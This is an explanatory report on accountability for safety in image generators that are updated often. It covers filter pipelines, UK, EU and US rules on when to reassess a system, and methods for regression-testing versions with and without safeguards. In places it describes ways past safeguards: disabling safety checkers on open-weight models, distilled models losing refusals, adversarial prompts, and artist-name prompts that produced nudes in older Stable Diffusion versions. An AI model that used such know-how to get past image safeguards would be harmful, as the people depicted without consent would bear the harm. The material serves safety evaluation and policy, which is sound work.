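# Accountability for the safety of image generators that are updated often

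## What an update changes and who answers for it

An image generator is a program that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Most current products can also work from photographs that the user uploads. Some generators are built into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or into social networks. Others, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, are distributed as files that people run on their own computers. Developers replace their generators with new versions every few months. A new version usually draws better pictures, and it may also differ in what it will draw, whom it will depict and how easily viewers mistake its pictures for photographs.

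An update is any change to a released image generator that can alter its outputs: new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), new filters, a new policy or a new product feature. This definition is broad because a safety test of a finished product measures many parts working together, and a change to any of them can make the result outdated. The provider is the company or group that develops the generator and releases its versions.

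### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks a chatbot to show her on a beach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how ChatGPT handles such a request. (A system card is a provider's published account of a release's risks, tests and safeguards.) The chat model processes the request first and can refuse to start the image tool. If it proceeds, classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) check the text and the photograph and can block the request before any image is generated. These classifiers are part of the safeguards, which are the filters and monitors around a model, as distinct from the model's own behaviour.

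A provider can change what users get by retraining only the chat model at this first stage. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules, OpenAI counted 95.5% of outcomes as safe with the filters alone, and 97.1% when the chat model could also refuse. With those refusals added, the system's score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

Updates also change the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that check the prompt. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a large language model that does that job, and lists a further check of the uploaded photograph and the prompt together. The beach request shows why a joint check might help, since the photograph and the sentence are each innocent and any problem lies in the combination.

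Uploaded images need their own filters. For the 2025 release, OpenAI built a classifier that labels each uploaded image as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the images of children (its recall), but one in five of the images it labelled "child" showed something else (80% precision). OpenAI had tuned it to err towards the "child" label. The classifier supported a policy that barred users from editing photographs of children at launch, though OpenAI said it would consider allowing such edits later. Lifting that ban would be an update even though it would require no new weights.

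A developer may loosen its content rules as its models become more capable. OpenAI had tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. With the 2025 release, it allowed depictions of adult public figures, subject to its rules on violence, erotic content and similar material, and let those who objected opt out. At the same time, it began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

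If the request passes, the model generates the image and a second set of filters checks it. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, trained to judge images against its content policies. Stable Diffusion's safety checker is simpler. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the checker converts the finished image into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to a set of predefined unsafe concepts. The checker plays no part in training the model, so a developer can change the checker without changing the images the model generates.

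Several stages can each prevent the same bad outcome, so the final picture reveals little about which stage prevented it. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools such as web search before drawing. On prompts OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, the standard mode produced a violating image 22.0% of the time before filtering. The thinking mode did so 6.7% of the time, because OpenAI had trained it to turn such requests into acceptable ones. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.1% and 99.2%. A weaker output filter would let through far more violating images in the standard mode than in the thinking mode, which tests of the end result would not have predicted.

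The last stage is display. ChatGPT attaches provenance metadata in the industry format C2PA, and for version 2.5 OpenAI added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Product design matters as much as software at this stage, because a chatbot shows the picture to one person, whereas a generator built into a social network, as Grok is on X, can show it to the public immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced an option to share a picture together with its prompt, so that others can rerun the prompt with their own photographs. If a prompt gets past the filters, that option could help it spread.

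### Diffusion models and multimodal language models

The drawing step itself works in one of two main ways, and the difference affects what an update can touch.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. It learned to do this from images to which its developers had added noise. Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide every step, a network called a U-Net removes the noise, and a third component converts between pixels and a compressed form that takes less computation to process. Wu and colleagues traced what changed between versions. Version 1.5 was trained on unfiltered data, but Stability AI filtered some adult content from the training data for version 2.1. Later versions also had stronger text encoders. In the XL version of July 2023, the U-Net grew from about 860 million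 parameters to 2.6 billion, and Stability AI did not disclose whether or how it had filtered the training data.

A multimodal large language model handles text and images within one system. OpenAI describes its 2025 generator as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, basing each piece on the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces a sentence word by word. Such a model uses what it has learned about language and the world when it produces an image. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two recent Stable Diffusion models with five multimodal ones. When they translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models produced damaged or unrelated images, while several multimodal models understood the request and produced unsafe images.

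Updates are normally meant to improve a model's comprehension, which here is also the source of the risk. An engineer can replace a diffusion model's text encoder and leave a record of the change. Updates are harder to isolate when one network both processes text and generates images, because further training meant to improve its conversation might also change its images.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and the pace of release

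OpenAI's generators are hosted models, which run on the provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw them for everyone at once. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers and its product announcements.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Image generation inside GPT-4o takes over from DALL·E in ChatGPT |
| 23 April 2025 | gpt-image-1 opens to developers |
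| 6 October 2025 | gpt-image-1-mini, a cheaper variant |
| 16 December 2025 | gpt-image-1.5, with more precise editing of uploaded photographs |
| 9 January 2026 | Fix to photo editing in 1.5; same version name |
| 21 April 2026 | gpt-image-2, with a thinking mode in ChatGPT |
| 20 August 2026 | Transparent backgrounds for gpt-image-2; same version name |
| 8 September 2026 | gpt-image-2.5 in two variants, Sunburst and Flare |
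| 4 November 2026 | gpt-image-2.6, with animated images; new editing controls for 2.5 as well |

The last two versions of OpenAI's image generator came out only eight weeks apart. People were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools at the September launch, and 4 billion a week by November, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). They therefore made more than 24 billion images between the two releases, which shows how many can be made before a slow evaluation is finished.

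The entries without a new name deserve as much attention as the others. The January fix stopped the model from using high fidelity for edits when developers had chosen low, which could plausibly affect how recognisable a person remains in an altered photograph. The August feature reached even the copy of gpt-image-2 labelled 21 April 2026, so a dated label does not guarantee an unchanged product. A name can also move to a different model. In January 2026 OpenAI pointed "sora-2", the name of its video generator, at a newer version, and developers who wanted the old one had to request it by date. OpenAI writes in its system cards that it has "continuously improved" its filters since 2025, but it gives no dates. Anyone testing a hosted model should record the date of the test as well as the version.

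Providers also retire hosted models. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It scheduled gpt-image-1.5 to shut down on 1 December 2026, less than a year after its release, and gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so old versions stay in use after an update. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of such models. The provider can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and whoever runs the model controls the rest of the pipeline, including any external safety mechanisms. Leng and colleagues disabled all of these mechanisms on the seven downloadable models in their main experiment to measure the models alone, and a user who wants to make unsafe images can do the same.

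### The harms at issue

Sexual images of real people made without their consent are perhaps the clearest case of a harm that grows with ordinary product improvement. OpenAI announced version 1.5 of its image generator in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), promising "more believable clothing and hairstyle try-ons" and edits that keep a person's appearance consistent. Someone who wants to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude needs those same abilities, and only the safeguards can stop them.

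Child sexual abuse material has the strictest controls. OpenAI compares uploads with databases of known material, uses a classifier to detect new material, and reports confirmed matches to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes much the same process.

OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. The same picture may therefore break the rules in one request but not in another.

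Unlike the other problems, demographic stereotypes can be shown only across many pictures. When OpenAI gave its models prompts such as "a doctor" that left gender open, 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were male, compared with 79% for its 2025 successor. Updates can also increase stereotyping. Wu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew only one gender for two of ten occupations, while the later XL version did so for eight.

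People can also use image generators to deceive others with forged evidence, fake scenes of political events, and pictures made for fraud. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of version 2.5 would allow more convincing deepfakes.

Providers also test for other dangers. For version 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine images containing instructions, and the expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a novice.

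Automated tests cover some of these harms better than others. A classifier can detect nudity or blood from the image alone, but not whether the person depicted exists or consented, or whether someone will submit a picture of a dented car to an insurer. Wu and colleagues and Leng and colleagues both sort unsafe images into sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political categories, none of which is defined by lack of consent. In its results for version 2.5, OpenAI places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", alongside religious satire and attempts to trick the filters.

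### Who answers, and to whom

To be accountable is to have a duty to answer to someone, provide evidence, and face consequences. Any of these can be missing. A system card provides evidence, but its readers usually have no right to a reply. A court can award damages, but it will struggle to do so if nobody recorded which version and filter settings produced the disputed image.

Seven parties have some part in this, with very different views of the system.

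| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, weights, internal tests; for hosted models, also requests and blocked images | Everything in a hosted model; only future releases of an open-weight one |
| Platform that deploys the model | Its own users' requests, images and complaints | Features, access, extra filters, whether images go public |
| Host of weights | Uploaded files and their documentation | Whether its site offers the files; not copies already downloaded |
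| Outside tester | Outputs, refusals, published documents; also the weights of open models | Nothing directly; it can publish or report its findings |
| Regulator | Published material and whatever the law lets it demand | The provider's or platform's conduct, through orders and fines, within its territory |
| User | Their own requests and results | Their own conduct; with open weights, the entire pipeline |
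| Person depicted | Often only the image, once it circulates | Little directly; they can complain, sue or, where one exists, use an opt-out |

One company may hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, where it is both provider and platform. When another business builds on the same model through OpenAI's programming interface, that business becomes the platform, and the safeguards may differ. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that gpt-image-2 refused requests made through the interface that always succeeded in ChatGPT, even with the developer's moderation setting at "low". For one prompt, describing a goth aerobics show, the output filter had flagged the picture as sexual. This is a single anecdote, and the error was on the cautious side, but it suggests that a safety result for ChatGPT may not hold for every product that runs on the same weights.

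The person depicted has the most at stake and the least information. She did not choose the product and probably cannot tell which one made the picture. The version that made it may also have been withdrawn by the time she finds the picture. If she discovers in early 2027 an image that somebody made with gpt-image-1.5, the ordinary service for that version will have closed, and an outside expert will need OpenAI's help to run it and show how easily it produced such pictures.

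## Deciding which updates need a new safety assessment

Between March 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made at least nine changes to its image generator, ranging from new models to a fix to one editing setting. Testing each of them in full would be expensive, and some, such as support for transparent backgrounds, look harmless. Providers and testers therefore need a trigger, meaning a rule for when an old safety result stops counting and the system needs a new assessment. The obvious candidates are a new version name, the amount of computing power used in training, a measured change in behaviour, a new feature and a scheduled date. Each would miss updates that matter, and lawmakers in the UK, the EU and the US have chosen different ones.

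### What each trigger catches

A new version name is the easiest trigger for a new assessment for outsiders to use, because it is public. But a tester who looked only for new names would have missed OpenAI's January 2026 fix to photo editing and every undated change to its filters. How much a tester can learn from a name also depends on how the provider names its models. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* contrasts Anthropic's dated identifiers, which always refer to the same model version, with Google's "latest" labels, which Google can reassign to a newer version.

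Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it because developers can estimate it before any testing, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A compute threshold would require a new assessment for a new generation of an image generator, but not for a looser filter or a new policy, since neither involves training. Compute also bears little relation to the harm at issue here, because one person with one graphics card can adapt a downloadable model to draw a particular woman from a few photographs of her.

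The provider can run a small, fixed set of prompts on every new build and order a full assessment if the results change. This comes closer to what an evaluator cares about because it measures behaviour directly. However, it only works for harms that the prompts cover, and the results depend on whether the provider measures before or after filtering. Filters can hide a large difference between models, as the two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed.

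A change in results is also a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish a regression (a safety property that is worse in the new version than in the old one). TAIRC recounts a study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI language models. The newer versions did better on some tasks and worse on others. They seemed to have become worse at writing code that ran, but the code did better once the researchers corrected some superficial formatting.

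Reassessing safety whenever a feature is added catches risks that no test of the model alone could show, because the same model does more damage behind a public "edit this photo" button than in a private chat. However, this approach misses unannounced retraining, and the decision about what counts as a feature usually falls to an employee of the company that wants to launch it.

Scheduled reviews catch gradual changes in risk. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) that online services review their risk assessments at least every 12 months, even without a significant change, because small changes add up and users find new ways to behave badly. But a year is a long time for an image generator, and gpt-image-1.5's entire lifespan could fall between two annual reviews.

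TAIRC argues that no single schedule suits every case and that the need for a new assessment should depend on the claim being made. This is good advice, and it is easy to apply, because an evaluator who lists the parts of the system that each claim depends on already has most of a policy for when to reassess. For example, the claim "without its filters, this model draws nudity in 2% of tests" needs a new test when the weights change but not when the output filter does. The claim "users of this app cannot undress a photograph of a real person" depends on the weights, the filters, the upload policy and the editing tools, so it needs a new test when any of them changes.

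### The UK: before any significant change

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has the broadest legal trigger for a new assessment. Section 9 requires the company that runs a regulated service to carry out a further "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The section does not mention compute or version names. The company that runs the service may not be the one that built the model.

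Ofcom treats a change as significant if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. Very minor or routine changes do not count, but a fairly small change can qualify on a large service. For example, OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, so if the share of violating images rose by 0.1 percentage points, there would be 4 million more of them each week.

Several of Ofcom's indicators of a significant change fit updates to image generators. A change is very likely to be significant if it materially affects children or how well the existing safety measures work. Ofcom also lists new functions and changes to content rules, such as a decision to allow adult content. Its examples include a new machine-learning model in a recommender system, but not a new image model. Under Ofcom's test for child sexual abuse images, a service that lets people generate, upload or share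 images, and that has many other risk factors such as child users and direct messaging, should normally rate itself high risk. To rate itself low risk because of its safeguards, it would generally need effective systems that review every image.

Ofcom evidently has generative tools in mind. In March, Ofcom (2026) complained that children widely use new AI tools "without parents knowing they have been tested for safety", and said it expected platforms to assess significant updates before deploying them and to notify it that they had done so.

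The assessment must cover 18 kinds of priority illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual exploitation, and consider how easily, quickly and widely the service can spread such content. Every service must keep a record of its assessment, but only those in Category 1 (the largest social platforms) and Category 2A (the largest search services) must routinely send Ofcom a copy and publish a summary. *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* (Littlewood and Miah, 2026) gives the first deadlines as October 2026 for the copies and November 2026 for the summaries. The public can therefore read the findings in these summaries, including levels of risk, but has no right to the full record.

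A weak assessment can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has asked 11 platforms for revised assessments or further information, and it gave one of them, Snapchat, a final opportunity to comply through a formal process.

The large gap is in which services must comply with the Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The duty Ofcom describes for services that publish pornography is to check users' ages. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists X and Instagram in Category 1, but lists ChatGPT only for its search function, with no finding about the rest of the chatbot. The same image model could therefore trigger an assessment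 when a social network adopts it but not when its developer offers it in a standalone app.

The government is trying to close that gap. In April 2026 the minister Sarah Jones told MPs that an amendment would give ministers the power to extend the Act to unregulated chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the plan also covers media generators. Until ministers use the power, section 9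 places no duty on a developer who replaces the model in a standalone image generator.

### A first test: Instagram Instants

On 6 October, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it in May (Ofcom, 2026). Although Instants is a photo-sharing feature, not an image generator, the case is the most useful test so far of how the trigger applies to a new function in an existing product. It is Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the Act (Fox, 2026).

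Ofcom is investigating whether Meta made a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content and the risks to children from Instants, an Instagram feature. "Significant changes to platforms must be risk assessed before they're launched," said George Lusty, Ofcom's director of enforcement. Instants sends a photograph as soon as the user takes it, with a button to undo, and recipients can open it once. The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026) reports that many people did not realise their photographs would be sent immediately and sent pictures they had taken only as a test.

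Meta says it carried out a risk analysis and briefed Ofcom several times before the launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. It also points to the feature's safeguards, which block screenshots and forwarding. Meta does not seem to be arguing that Instants was too small a change to need an assessment. If that is right, the dispute is about the quality of the assessment, and Ofcom's decision could show how much work a "suitable and sufficient" assessment requires for a single feature. Ofcom has opened an investigation but has not found that Meta broke the law.

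The Act requires the assessment before launch, but Ofcom opened its case about five months after launch. OpenAI went from gpt-image-2 to gpt-image-2.5 in five months, so a regulator that took as long to open a case about an image generator might well be investigating a version that the provider had already replaced.

Outsiders may also wait a long time to read Meta's account. Meta has reportedly appealed against Instagram's place in Category 1, and Littlewood and Miah explain that an appeal suspends the category's extra duties, including publishing a summary. The duty to assess a significant change still applies, because it covers every user-to-user service regardless of category.

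### The EU: one duty for platforms, another for models

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a similar requirement with a higher threshold. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". They must assess systemic risks every year, and also before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The Act does not define "critical". The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors and to fundamental rights, so sexual images of real people fit well within them.

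The platform sends its report to the Commission and to its national regulator, and must hand over supporting documents if they ask. It must publish the report, without confidential material, within three months of receiving its independent auditor's report. Because the audit comes after the assessment, readers may not learn about the risks of a new feature until long after its launch.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on developers of "general-purpose" models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative criterion for such a model is that it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The basic duties concern documents. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, though developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The Act requires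 safety evaluation only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

Under the guidelines, when a developer continues to train its own model, the result counts as the same model, and the developer must update the documentation. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the test becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

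The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, has the best-designed trigger for a new assessment of any of these texts. Developers of systemic-risk models give the AI Office a "Model Report" that explains why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, such as further training, new tools, new uses or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete the new assessment before release. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks.

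This is close to TAIRC's principle that the trigger should follow the claim, but the Code applies it to rather different dangers. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fake nudes are not among these four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

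### US state laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold.

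A separate image model such as Stable Diffusion falls far below that figure. An image generator inside a large multimodal model might come within the law as part of the larger model, but the assessment would be about catastrophic risk. California defines this as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The few images of bioweapon instructions that worried OpenAI's expert would be relevant, but not sexual images of a classmate, however many the update made possible. These state laws therefore don't require a new assessment for most of the harms that image generators cause.

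### Sorting five updates

Suppose a developer offers a hosted generator in its own app and also releases an open-weight model. A social network with more than 45 million EU users licenses the hosted generator.

| Update | Practical triggers that fire | Legal triggers that fire | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights for the hosted model | New name (usually); compute, if the retraining was large; measured change | AI Act: updated documents, and an assessment only for a systemic-risk model. UK: if the network adopts the weights and risk changes | Provider; then the network |
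| Looser output filter on the network | Measured change, if testers include the filters | UK: very likely. Digital Services Act: if the impact is critical | The network |
| Edit button under every photograph on the network | New feature | UK: yes. Digital Services Act: very probably | The network |
| Faster distilled version in the developer's app | New name; measured change | AI Act only, and perhaps not even that if training used little compute | Provider |
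| A user's fine-tuned copy of the open-weight model | None, unless somebody tests it | Almost certainly none | Nobody, before release |

The edit button is the easiest case to decide. It needs a new assessment even though the model has not changed, because it gives a large audience a new function and lets them use it on other people's photographs. Regulators in several countries pursued X in 2026 over image editing by Grok. The network would learn little about this risk from a test of the model in the developer's app, so it needs to test the button itself, with the network's own filters and rules on whose pictures a stranger may alter.

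Changes to the filter are harder to deal with because they are easy to hide. In a few minutes, an engineer can change the score at which a filter blocks an image, and outsiders will see no new version name. Ofcom's indicators cover this change on a social network, but the UK duty does not apply in the developer's own app, where only the provider's internal policy can require a new assessment.

To make a distilled version, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may learn to produce images without learning everything the large one had learned about when to refuse, particularly if few of its training examples were refused requests. Its speed also lets someone trying to get past the filters make more attempts in an evening. Despite these risks, the less compute the training uses, the less likely it is to trigger a legal duty.

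The user's copy shows that this kind of harm can take far less computation than a compute threshold would catch. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second will do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in ten hours. The EU's fallback figure for an ordinary general-purpose model is roughly nine thousand times higher. The user may be breaking another law, since Stephenson Harwood notes that the UK's new Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply "nudification tools". But prosecuting the user would not produce a safety assessment. If the user uploads the copy to a model-sharing website, that site may have its own duties under the Online Safety Act, but it did not build the model and may receive a great many such files.

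### Does frequent assessment slow down safety fixes?

Suppose a provider learns on a Friday that a phrase gets past its filter and produces nude pictures of real people. It can block the phrase within an hour. If it must first write a risk assessment, people will keep making those pictures over the weekend. Engineers who expect paperwork after every change may also hold their fixes for one large release, which is worse for users and makes the effect of each fix harder to isolate.

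The wording of the UK duty partly supports this objection. Section 9 applies to "any significant change" and makes no exception for changes that reduce risk, so a much stricter filter on a very large service could count as significant.

A common answer is to match the depth of an assessment to the change, and the UK rules allow this to a considerable extent. Blocking one phrase looks like the sort of routine change that Ofcom exempts. For larger changes, the assessment need only cover the impacts of that change, and Ofcom accepts a review of specific aspects of a service outside the annual cycle. However, it warns that a change may affect other parts of the service, and the company may then have to reassess the whole service. Under a similar scale that TAIRC proposes for evaluators, a low-stakes demonstration needs only a dated note that outputs may change, but a test that supports a consequential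 public use may need repeating after any relevant change to the model, the prompts or the safety layer.

Safety fixes need some checking because they can also make a model refuse permitted requests. When OpenAI added refusals to its chat model, the model turned away more of these requests. Testing an update on a fixed set of allowed and forbidden prompts would reveal this kind of side effect within hours.

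Whether an update tightens or loosens safeguards should matter more than the size of the change. A provider that tightens a filter in an emergency can run a quick check, release the fix and complete a fuller review over the following days, because a fix that proves too strict can be undone and will mostly annoy users in the meantime. When a provider loosens a filter or adds an editing tool, people can save and share the resulting pictures before anyone reverses the change. Those updates can wait until they have been assessed, especially since the people harmed by a mistake are not the ones who would benefit from an earlier launch.

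## Running the same safety test on the old and the new version

Once evaluators decide that an update needs a new assessment, they usually want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. They can find out directly by giving both versions the same requests and counting the failures. A count for one version alone means little, because it depends on how provocative the requests were and how strict the judging was. In a comparison, most of these effects apply to both versions and cancel out.

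The usual measure is the unsafe score. For a single prompt, it is the share of generated images that a safety classifier labels unsafe, so three out of ten gives 0.3. A model's score is the average over prompts.

### Fixing the prompts, the settings and the judge

The tester should choose the prompts before seeing any of the new version's images, and should include adversarial ones. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator on seven image collections that differed in size and in how much unsafe material they contained. They gave each resulting model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm. About 1% of the images from ordinary prompts were unsafe whatever the training data, but the share for adversarial prompts ranged from 18.3% to 29.2% across the models. A test with only ordinary prompts would have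 missed this difference, though it would still help testers find out whether a new version refuses too much.

Settings, such as the number of steps a diffusion model takes to remove noise, can also change the result. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, gave the open-weight model FLUX Dev 1,000 prompts likely to produce nudity. A nudity detector flagged 25.6% of the images generated at the default of 50 steps and 28.1% of those generated at 16. A tester who ran the old version at 50 steps and the new one at 16 could therefore report a regression caused by the settings.

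Sometimes, however, the update itself changes a setting. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large that needs 4 steps instead of 28. The detector flagged 32.3% of Turbo's images and 24.3% of Large's, which supports the concern that a faster copy may lose some of the original's safety. Running both models with the same number of steps would have meant testing a setup that hardly anyone uses. It makes sense to test each version at its own defaults first, because that is what users get, and to match the settings in a second run if the tester wants to know what caused the difference.

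A tester has to use the same judge (the classifier that labels the images) for both versions. When Friedrich and colleagues gave one model's images to four judges, the share labelled unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four judges ranked the main training conditions in the same order. A tester can therefore put some trust in a difference measured by one judge, but should not compare a new score with an old published score from a different judge.

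Testers should keep the old version's images as well as its scores, so that they can relabel the images when a better judge becomes available. If the model is hosted, they may not be able to generate the images again later. For example, outsiders will no longer be able to generate images with gpt-image-2 once OpenAI closes it in February 2027.

### Generating, labelling and comparing

The next step is to generate several images per prompt from each version. A number called the seed determines the random noise behind each picture, and a prompt that produces a harmless picture with one seed may produce a nude with another. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts through one model with 16 seeds each. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and 40% did with only some seeds. With one image per prompt, the results for that 40% would have depended partly on chance.

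*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that extra samples per prompt soon stop helping much. The paper is about language models, but the same arithmetic applies to image generators. If the prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, taking two samples per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and taking ten cuts it by 60%. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Ten images per prompt, the number that both Wu and colleagues and Leng and colleagues used, is therefore close to the useful limit, and beyond that a tester would do better to spend the money on more prompts.

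The average failure rate across images understates how likely a user who keeps generating images is to get an unsafe one. Ziv and Sharif also counted a prompt as unsafe if any of five images failed. By that measure, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large failed on 52.4% of prompts, and Turbo on 58.7%. The tester can calculate both measures from the same images.

After labelling the images, the tester subtracts the old score from the new one for each prompt separately, because an average can hide prompts that got worse. Suppose the old version scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on three prompts, and the new version scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The average improves from 0.47 to 0.37, but the third prompt used to be safe and now fails four times in ten.

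Finally, somebody has to look at the pictures behind the largest differences. Wu and colleagues looked for improvements by examining pictures from prompts that scored at least 0.5 on the oldest version and below 0.5 on the newest. An evaluator looking for regressions should also examine pictures from prompts that were mostly safe before the update and mostly unsafe after it.

Looking at the images may still not show why the unsafe rate changed. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and the copies' average unsafe rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. This variation hardly matters for a release decision, because users will get one particular copy. But a provider that wants to attribute a drop of three percentage points to its new data filter would need to train more than one copy to be sure.

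### With and without the safeguards

A tester should run the comparison twice, once on the whole product with its filters and once on the model alone. The first run measures what ordinary users can obtain today, and the second measures what somebody could obtain by getting past the filters.

Figures in *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) show how easily the two get mixed up. They give the probability of an unsafe image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, for the same model with its official safety filter, and for version 2.1, which Stability AI trained on filtered data.

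| Type of content | 1.4 alone | 1.4 with safety filter | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 25% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| All seven types tested | 27% | 21% | 24% |

Without the filter, the new model did modestly better than the old one, with the overall figure falling from 27% to 24%. Comparing the new model with the filtered old version would wrongly suggest that the update had made things worse, because the filter had lowered the old model's figure to 21%. The filter mostly blocked sexual content and caught very little self-harm. If a provider released a model that draws more self-harm, this filter would therefore stop few of the extra images.

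A full comparison takes four runs, testing the old and new models each with and without safeguards. If the provider changed the filter and the model in the same release, a fifth run of the old model with the new filter helps separate the two effects. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison on a hosted model because they cannot switch the filters off.

In the filtered runs, the judge must be a different classifier from the product's own output filter. Otherwise the filter will already have removed every image the judge would flag, and the score will be zero however bad the remaining images are. The tester should also count blocked requests separately. If the data leaves them out, the score covers only the prompts that got through, which may differ between the two versions.

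### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Wu and colleagues did the first study to follow one family of image generators through its updates in this way. They turned the safety filter off and tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in October 2022), 2.1 (December 2022) and XL (July 2023). Their findings about these models are now mainly of historical interest, but their method is still a good example to follow.

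The study used 1,334 prompts from five sources. The largest group, 500, came from the forum 4chan, and most of these used explicit sexual words. Another 404 came from Lexica, a site that collects prompts. Two research collections supplied 200 each, all of which had already led to an image flagged as unsafe. The last 30 followed templates that covered all five of the study's categories, from sexually explicit to political. Each version generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 40,020 images.

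Stable Diffusion's average unsafe score fell from 0.209 in version 1.5 to 0.144 in version 2.1 and 0.113 in XL. These scores came from its own safety checker, which had matched human labels on about 80% of a test set. On a smaller sample, the score fell by 63% between version 1.5 and XL when measured with the safety checker, and by 38% when measured with a second classifier. The direction of the change seems reliable, but its size depends on the classifier used.

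The pictures help to explain the fall. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 drew nudes when asked for "low-poly art" in the manner of Bouguereau, a painter known for female figures, while XL drew low-poly art. When a prompt named an erotic comic artist but added "with clothes", the two older versions still exposed the figure. The researchers suspected that these versions had associated certain artists' names with nudity without learning much else about their style.

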